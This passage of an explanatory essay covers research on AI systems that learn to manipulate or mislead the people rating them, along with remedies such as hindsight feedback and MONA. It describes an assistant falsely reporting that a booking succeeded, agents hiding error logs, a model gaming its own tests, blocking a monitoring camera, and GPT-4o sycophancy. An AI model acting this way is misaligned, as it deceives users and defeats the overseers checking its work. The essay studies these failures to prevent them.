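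Each of these therapy conversations consisted of a single reply, so a short horizon did not protect users. The model mostly exploited wishes that users already had. In a two-turn setting, it also learned to change what users did. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

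They also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how users would respond. The results show that an AI system can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a weakness in the people who supply the reward, but not how common such weaknesses are or how far real preferences would move.

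### An experiment with real users

The best evidence from real users comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned US users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

The algorithm changed the opinions of people who had previously used the chronological feed. Compared with those who stayed on that feed, they were:

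- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off. This could also help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only tested switching the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

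Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. Such identities may take longer than a few weeks to shift, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*.

The experiment shows that a real feed can influence its users and that the influence can continue after they stop using it. It does not show that X's system had an incentive to change opinions, because the researchers compared two feeds and did not vary the reward or the horizon. The shift could have been a side effect of promoting posts that hold people's attention. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders with long horizons discover harmful strategies.

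### Which influence is legitimate?

A designer who could measure influence perfectly would still not know which influence to prevent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but when she is energised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her again whenever she is tired.

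Many people would approve of the nudge, or at least find it less objectionable than converting Bob. Yet the two cases have the same mathematical structure, with the same actions, rewards and changes of view. No formula that uses only this structure can favor nudging Diana without also favoring converting Bob. A designer can add information to tell the cases apart, but then has to decide which information matters.

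One reply is that if the ratings are right, converting Bob is best for him, since his later pleasure outweighs his earlier objection. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the ratings of the original and the converted Bob are comparable. The original Bob also cannot solve the problem by objecting more strongly when the horizon is longer, because the converted Bob could raise his ratings in response, and the escalation would never end.

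*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes asking people which changes in their preferences they would welcome. It criticises penalising every departure from the "natural" path, because some users like how a recommender changes their tastes and the penalty would block those changes too. Asking would help with Diana if she says in advance that she wants to become someone who exercises. But preferences about preferences can also change. Bob may be grateful for his conversion once it has happened, so the designer still has to decide when to ask him.

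The natural path of a person's preferences is also hard to define. On X, people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to follow, so leaving it did not show what their opinions would have been if they had never used it.

ParetoUD avoids choosing between versions of a person by requiring all of them to agree. It works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, Derek and Diana, it allows only doing nothing, because a single possible version of a person can block a change that all the others want.

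Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that seems wrong in some cases or is too cautious to be useful in others. They suspect that no definitive answer exists, but they are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose preferences are changing without a theory of whose view counts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and treats the central problem of alignment as measuring and governing AI's influence on how preferences form. Doing so would make the influence visible, but someone would still have to judge which influence is acceptable.

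## Feedback given before or after the consequences are known

Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, gave misleading ratings because the system had changed what he wanted. A system can also cause misleading ratings by changing what people believe, even if what they want stays the same. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one has it. The shopper rates the chatbot highly, buys the television and discovers at home that it doesn't have 8K. They still want 8K, so they would now give the chatbot a lower rating.

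Waiting for the consequences can correct a false belief in this way, but it can't undo a change of preferences like Bob's.

### A conversation is only the beginning

Developers often treat a conversation as a complete episode and ask for a rating when it ends. The shopper gives this rating before buying the television and watching it for years, so the conversation is only a prefix and the rating is foresight feedback. The chatbot can raise the rating by making the shopper too optimistic.

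Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this into a formula. The conversation ends at step $k$, the person acts for another $N$ steps, and their utility is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the person's action and $\theta$ stands for their preferences, which don't change. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $\mathbb E[U\mid s,z]$ be the utility they can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The foresight and hindsight values of the conversation are

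$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\,\mathbb E[U\mid s,z],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim W}\,\mathbb E[U\mid s,z].$$

The distribution $b(\cdot\mid z)$ represents the person's beliefs about the world, which the conversation has influenced. $W$ is a separate world model's prediction. Advice that leads to a better decision raises both values. A false claim can raise the foresight value just by changing $b$, but it affects the hindsight value only through the decision it causes.

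Exposing people to real consequences is slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A language model predicts what the person would decide and what would happen next, and the judge sees the predicted outcome before giving a rating.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise customers about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The customer chooses one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's wine list. The chatbot sees all these details, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement and sometimes also wants a low price.

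The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and -1 if the chosen option fails the requirement. If it meets the requirement, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose two televisions have 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, while a third has only 4K and costs \$1,010. A customer who needs 8K gets a utility of 1 from the first, 0.77 from the second and -1 from the third. The researchers measured satisfaction separately on a scale from 1 to 5, which they then converted to a scale from -1 to 1.

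The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers, their ratings and the outcomes. For each kind of advice, the researchers generated 10,000 training comparisons in which a simulated customer chose between two providers' service. With immediate feedback, the customer chose straight after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", the customer first received limited information about the result, such as whether the purchase met the requirement.

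The researchers trained some chatbots with PPO and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. For Llama-2-7B as a shopping adviser, the results were:

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | -0.51 |
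| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. By the end of the PPO run, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable, because that is the only outcome with negative utility. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and utility rose. Restaurant and course advice showed the same contrast.

A developer who looked only at ratings would have chosen the worse chatbot, which averaged about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the hindsight-trained one. The hindsight-trained chatbot still fell far short of the utility of 1 that comes from buying the cheapest suitable option.

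### What real shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use Llama-3-8B shopping chatbots trained with DPO. Each participant received a requirement, chose which questions to ask and read answers the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

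| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. After they learned one piece of information, their ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice. But the purchases were imaginary, and the requirement made clear what counted as success, whereas people who follow career advice can rarely tell so clearly whether it worked.

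The effects of training also spread beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models only on shopping conversations, then ran them on general tests of truthfulness and privacy.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented answers to questions (HaluEval) | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Accuracy on hallucination tasks (TrustLLM) | 44% | 43% | 50% |
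| Refusing to reveal private email addresses (TrustLLM) | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| Answers that shift with the user's preferences (TrustLLM, lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Hindsight training also beat immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Several of the differences are small, but hindsight training did better in every comparison. Rewarding false claims about televisions seems to have made the model slightly less truthful in general.

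### Keeping the simulated outcome independent

The simulation helps only if the chatbot's claims don't determine the simulated facts. If the world model's input included the conversation, and it simulated the cheapest television as having 8K resolution because the chatbot said so, the simulated customer would be happy and the false claim would earn a high rating again. Liang and colleagues therefore propose leaving the conversation out of the world model's input when it predicts the facts. The conversation should affect the outcome only through what the customer does.

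A world model's independence from what the customer is told can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one -1 and no purchase 0. A certain television has a 20% chance of being suitable, so buying it is worth -0.6 on average. The world model wrongly puts the chance at 40%, which gives the purchase a value of -0.2 and still correctly favors not buying. A false sales pitch makes the customer put the chance at 90%, which gives the purchase a value of 0.8.

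Right after the pitch, the customer expects $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and gives a high rating. In the simulation, the purchase is worth $0.4-0.6=-0.2$ on average. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so hindsight training favours honesty even though the world model's estimate is twice the true chance.

In line with this, Liang and colleagues' PPO experiment produced a true utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes and 0.18 when a much larger model did. They argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort errors that don't depend on what it says. But it could still learn to exploit them. If the world model put the chance at 60%, selling the television would earn 0.2, and the chatbot would learn to recommend a product that usually disappoints.

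Customers can also be content with a poor choice because they never learn about the alternatives. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for \$950 and one for \$770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the expensive one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but with only this partial hindsight could not tell that the other model would have cost \$180 less.

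### A judge who sees only part of the episode

An evaluator who waits until the end may still have seen only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that installs software while the user reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages from the log, which makes a failed installation look the same as one the agent never attempted.

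For example, suppose half of all installations fail. A success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth -3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth -4 because the fault is harder to find. An attempt that leaves errors visible is worth $0.5\times5-0.5\times3=1$ on average, and an attempt that hides them is worth 0.5.

When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it did nothing, which is worth 0. They therefore rate an empty log at -2, higher than the -3 they give a visible error. Hiding errors gets the agent an average rating of $0.5\times5-0.5\times2=1.5$, so it learns to hide them. It would stop only if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 75%.

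Lang and colleagues proved a general result about this problem. For a complete history $h$, let $G(h)$ be the true return and $G_{\text{obs}}(h)$ the return the user expects from what they saw. Let $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the averages of these under a policy $\pi$. The average overestimate $E^+(\pi)$ is the average of $\max(0,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$, and the average underestimate $E^-(\pi)$ is the average of $\max(0,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Then

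$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's measure, the one that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. It either makes the user overestimate more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or makes the user underestimate less while doing worse work, which they call overjustification. For example, an agent overjustifies if it prints long logs that the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation succeeded.

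A designer who knows exactly what the user infers from each log can correct for it. In four small tests, this correction led to the best policy three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. Standard training failed in all four. The correction can't always work, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the designer can't learn from feedback on such logs which of the two the user would prefer.

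In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked a booking assistant for a ticket and rated it without seeing its actions or their consequences. The booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would find out at the airport, and a rating collected then would penalize the lie.

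When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who stays at home may never learn that the booking failed, so waiting longer for the rating would not expose this tactic.

### Ratings from live users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

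The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

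Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. That trial was a weak check on the new reward, since it also measured thumbs-up ratings and immediate preferences. OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

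*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) isolated the effect of such a reward more cleanly. It compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a response. In live tests, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and 0.3 raised it by 28%. The higher weight also lowered the model's helpfulness scores more.

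With too much weight on hearts, the model began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often leave a heart when a conversation ends.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of responses that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But users gave those hearts before the model had learned to elicit them. Hearts given in response to a farewell may not make users more likely to return, and people may also return to an assistant that is bad for them.

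### When people notice the harm

Later feedback helps only if people recognise what went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations in which it risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they came to regret, for instance by sending a partner messages it had drafted. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which most of these users still held.

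This comparison is partly circular, because expressions of regret helped identify the regretted actions. But it fits the explanation that a false belief also distorts later ratings until something corrects it. In a separate test, the researchers generated 32 responses to each prompt and selected the one that a standard reward model scored highest. This did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses, so a reward model that also rewards honesty and harmlessness does not necessarily reproduce users' immediate preferences.

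In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to ask eight real users to rate chatbot conversations twice. The users answered the same questions immediately and again when a related email appeared, on average 44 hours later. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

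The researchers collected both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Trust fell in 32 of these conversations and rose in 8. It was the only measure with a statistically significant change ($p=0.045$), but this is weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and tested several measures. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more critical, so the surveys may have caused some of the decline.

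An immediate rating, even when repeated many times, is still given before the later consequences are known. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. People with a sycophantic chatbot consistently rated it as more helpful and understanding than people with a neutral chatbot rated theirs. Yet they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.

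A developer who added up three weeks of session ratings would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot. The difference in social satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but the researchers found it only because they asked about life outside the conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes basing training rewards on such measures, including signs that users are losing skills. A model's rewards would then depend on effects that its users may not have noticed or connected with the model.

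### The costs of waiting

Advertisers have long had to learn from late results. *DMRL* (2026) describes the typical problem. A customer who has not bought yet looks the same as one who never will, so a system that learns too early treats future sales as failures. One remedy is to predict long-term results from early behaviour. This relies on foresight again, though a model makes the prediction instead of the user. A system trained on that prediction may learn to produce the early behaviour without the long-term result.

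How long to wait depends on how slowly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the largest possible total is 10, and the bound falls from 3.1 after ten steps to 0.05 after fifty. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible total is 100, and the bound is still 60 after fifty steps. A developer concerned about harms that emerge slowly may have to wait much longer than a training schedule allows. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should also state whose welfare they are optimising and over what horizon, since short-term and long-term benefits can conflict.

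Luck also affects late results more. Suppose good career advice raises a person's chance of getting a job from 50% to 60%. An evaluator would need about 390 outcomes for each kind of advice to distinguish it from useless advice with ordinary statistical confidence. An expert who read the advice might see the difference immediately. Following up with real people is also hard, because they forget what they asked, ignore surveys and may not want a browser extension to read their email.

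Simulated outcomes avoid most of the delay and intrusion, but they require a world model that can accurately predict what would happen. In the shopping experiments, a table listed each product's features, but no such table exists for questions like whether someone should leave their partner.

With either real or simulated hindsight, the system still influences the consequences being judged. In Williams and colleagues' smoking conversations, later ratings rewarded the harmful advice. Keeping the world model independent would not have helped, because the advice worked through what the users did, as good advice also does. Hindsight feedback can therefore reward a system for spending several steps arranging results that look good. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, reward hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes.

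## Training on one step at a time with far-sighted approval

When an overseer gives feedback after seeing the results, an agent can earn good feedback by arranging results that look good. Farquhar and colleagues try to remove this incentive with MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The training algorithm credits each action only with its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

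Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, which fails if an agent finds a plan whose flaws nobody recognises. MONA doesn't depend on anyone spotting the flaws, because the agent earns reward only for steps that look useful to the overseer and gains nothing from a hidden purpose those steps might serve later. The drawback is that the designer also loses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

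### Foresight from the overseer

An ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the action that maximises the expected value of $r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$, its own reward plus the discounted later ones. In state $s_i$, an agent trained with MONA looks for the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The later rewards are gone, and the approval takes their place. In the website example, the supervisor's score for the first step plays this part.

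The change to the training program is small. After each episode, the program cuts the record into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval of each step to that step's reward, and runs the usual update. The agent can still complete long tasks, because each approved step leads to a situation in which the overseer approves of the next one.

The overseer can put a lot of work into an approval. Farquhar and colleagues mention asking the agent to explain its action, consulting another AI model, or spending thousands of hours of research on a single decision. But the approval must not depend on what the action caused. This rules out step labels computed from fresh rollouts, such as those used in Math-Shepherd.

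For an agent that operates a computer, they would allow one exception and show the overseer the screen that appears right after the action. If an agent trying to book a restaurant table clicks the menu instead, an inattentive overseer might approve the click but would notice the mistake on the next screen.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents". Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, whereas a goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to produce the best outcome.

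In 2022 Ought made a broader case for supervising process. Its example was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they hadn't watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to trust AI systems for a similar reason, and proposed dividing long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. It gave most of the credit for these ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato also led the 2022 comparison of step labels and final-answer labels.

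Rewarding each step doesn't by itself stop later rewards from counting towards earlier actions, and Farquhar and colleagues regard preventing this as the main subject of their paper. When Steven Byrnes asked whether MONA was the scheme he had described in his essay on process-based supervision, they agreed it was the same idea.

### What the agent can gain from controlling

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step horizon removes an agent's control incentive over later states and rewards. Their proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity $X$ if the arrows lead from its action to $X$ and then to a reward that counts towards its objective.

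For an ordinary agent, the arrows form the path

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\dots\to s_j\to r_j,$$

where $s_i$ now stands for the state that the action affects first. Every later reward counts, so the incentive extends to the end of the episode.

For a MONA agent, only two paths end in a reward that counts:

$$a_i\to s_i\to r^I_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i\to s_i\to r^A_i.$$

The action still affects later states, but rewards from those states don't count toward the action. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence only $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. This still gives it a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action.

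The theorem is about incentives and does not guarantee good behaviour. An action that looks best in the short run may happen to set up a later hack, and the agent may then find the rest of the hack one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for multi-step hacks.

Two further results show how capable a one-step agent could be. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the agent chooses the action the Bellman equation prescribes, so it behaves optimally. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent that raised its reward from 0 to 2/3 by switching from room B to room C made this kind of improvement. Real overseers don't have exact values, so these results show only that a one-step horizon doesn't necessarily make an agent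 incompetent.

### Ten copies of an easy test

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests for a problem and then writing a program. A judge model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

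Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at both steps and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher on its own tests and lower on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Calling Python's built-in sorting function would also have passed, but it would have made the program eight characters longer and added 0.016 to the length penalty. Later in training, the model wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

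The main parts of the reward explain the difference. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Suppose a model can write thorough tests or easy ones, all correct, and its program would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Under ordinary training, the reward is $0.1+0.7=0.8$ for writing thorough tests and $0.1+1=1.1$ for writing easy ones. Under MONA, the reward is 0.1 for either.

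MONA thus removed the incentive to write easy tests without adding one to write thorough tests. The one-step reward might even slightly favour easy tests, since they are easier to write correctly. Still, the MONA model kept writing fairly varied tests. For example, on a task to capitalise the first and last letter of each word, its tests included whole sentences, while the ordinary model had already narrowed its tests to single words and an empty string.

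The gain in coding ability is harder to interpret. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, but they didn't give the judge this instruction. The MONA model therefore learned partly to stop following the instruction, which is little evidence that the method can teach a model something new. The comparison between the two methods is more convincing, because both started with the same instruction and the result held across ten runs of each.

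In another two-step task, which involved simulated loan applications, ordinary training led a model to base its decisions on nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while training with MONA did not.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected agents bidding against each other in repeated auctions to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA. The ordinarily trained agents instead tried colluding and then went back to competing, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

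### Blocking the camera

Two-step language-model episodes can't show what happens at horizons between one step and the full episode, so Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid based on a toy model by Stuart Armstrong. An agent can push two boxes into a hole, earning 1 for each box and losing 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both. If the honest route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 by the honest route and 1.80 by the hack.

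The researchers created a perfect overseer by working out the best policy for the intended task and using its values as approval. They then added random noise to this approval to imitate worse overseers, and varied how many steps of reward the algorithm counted.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered one box and stopped. Longer horizons made hacking more common. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and completing the task required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking.

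That last result is less useful than it sounds, because the researchers could recognise hacking. A designer who can't would have to choose a horizon without being able to tell whether it leads to hacking. The designer in the website example has the same problem when choosing how much weight to give the supervisor's scores.

The safe range also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons stayed safe. An agent trained without approval avoided hacking better than one trained with very noisy approval, though it needed a long horizon to learn the task.

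To test whether MONA worked only because the one-step agent never discovered the hack, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the hack away in about as many steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so it changes which behaviour earns more reward as well as which behaviour the agent tries.

An agent with a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In one constructed problem, a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns -91, because the pair of steps that looks better leads to a bad ending. Only an agent with the full horizon is certain to earn the most reward.

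### When outcomes get back into the approval

An overseer who finds it hard to predict the future might instead simulate it by having a frozen model finish the episode after each action. The resulting score could serve as the approval for that action. Because the model is frozen, the agent can't develop a joint plan with it during training.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, and the hacking came back. The agent learned to influence the frozen model's decision through what it passed on.

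The theorem shows why. With approval of this kind, the arrows run

$$a_i\to s_i\to\text{frozen model's action}\to\text{outcome}\to r^A_i,$$

so the agent again has an incentive to control what happens later. The approval is now an estimate of $Q^\mu$, the average final reward when a fixed policy $\mu$ takes over. A one-step agent improves on $\mu$ by that measure even when the final reward is wrong. On the website, any frozen model that submits the site will trigger the altered timing program, so tampering gets an approval of 15 in a single step.

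Approvals can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of forming them, here in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer forms the approval | What it can still reward |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Little beyond the overseer's own plans |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Actions that only look useful |
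| Relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster expects to succeed |
| Finishes the task in a simulation | Hacks that the overseer completes unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The same hacks as ordinary training |

Their main experiments used the second method. With the third method, a better forecast can make the approval worse. Traders in a prediction market might correctly forecast that editing the timing program will lead to a score of 15, but have no reason to mention that the score would be false.

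The shopping experiments seem to be evidence against this approach, since Liang and colleagues got more honest chatbots by waiting for the outcome before giving feedback. Farquhar and colleagues reply that sycophancy is a single-step hack. They think it is safer for future superhuman systems to keep foresight feedback and to deal with single-step hacks by helping overseers judge better.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. The shopper was a poor overseer because the chatbot supplied most of the facts. Someone with the table of product features would not have needed hindsight to reject the false claim about 8K resolution.

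If no one can tell in advance whether advice is good, judging it in hindsight uses information that approval lacks. The risk of using hindsight then depends on how much the system can influence the outcome. A shopping chatbot that answers a few questions has little chance to make its results look better than they are, but an agent that manages a company's accounts for a month has many.

### An overseer that has to learn

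*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the camera grid's perfect overseer, which had the right behaviour built in, with one that had to learn from examples.

He first checked the original contrast using the reference data that came with the public code instead of a new training run. The agents in that data used PPO.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
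| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they are not an independent replication. The third comes from Heath's own experiments. His overseer used two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the difference between these two probabilities.

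The agent with the learned overseer never hacked, but in about 88% of cases it also failed to do what it should. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned either the task or the hack.

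Another problem is that someone has to label examples of hacking to train the second classifier, which a designer who can't recognise the hack couldn't do. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an overseer can learn to give useful approval in the situation for which Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA.

### How much to judge at once

The case for MONA depends on people being able to judge a single action more reliably than a long plan. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation than a series of actions does, and that a series can lead to situations no human has encountered.

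But to judge whether an action will be useful, a MONA overseer has to predict what will follow from it. If the action is writing a job advert, for example, the overseer has to judge the advert before anyone has read it, whereas a manager could wait to see who applies.

The designer can make this easier by choosing smaller steps. If a step is too large, the model can complete an entire hack within it. In the coding task, the model could pass its own tests by writing a program that recognised each expected input and returned a stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some cases. The strategy didn't earn more reward in the end, because such programs were long and the reward penalised length, but MONA itself did not prevent it.

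They recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable damage on its own. For an agent using a computer, they suggest one step might contain about 100 clicks or similar actions, so a task of 5,000 clicks would need 50 judgements. They concede that for systems far more capable than people, a safe step might have to be very short, and that nobody knows how short.

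A model's written reasoning can be too long for a person to follow. In a discussion of the paper, a member of the team suggested having AI debaters argue about which of two next steps is better. A human would choose between the steps, and an automated judge would learn to imitate the human's choices. The human should prefer several steps that make sense to one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. The suggestion assumes that the debaters don't mislead the human. The team member considered this assumption fairly safe for reasoning of under a million tokens by systems that are not yet superhuman.

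The argument also assumes that single-step hacks do less harm than multi-step ones. Designers can limit what one step can affect, and Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent that exploits single steps to be useless more often than dangerous. This is plausible when the step is a mouse click, but less so when it is a message to a vulnerable person, as in the single-reply therapy conversations that Williams and colleagues studied.

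### Good plans that nobody would approve

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance.

Success in Go can be measured exactly, so a designer has no reason to accept this loss there. Where the measure may be wrong, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands could be brilliant or could score well only because of the error, and the overseer can't tell which. MONA rules out both kinds of plan, and how much is lost on balance depends on how often such plans are good and how much damage the bad ones do.

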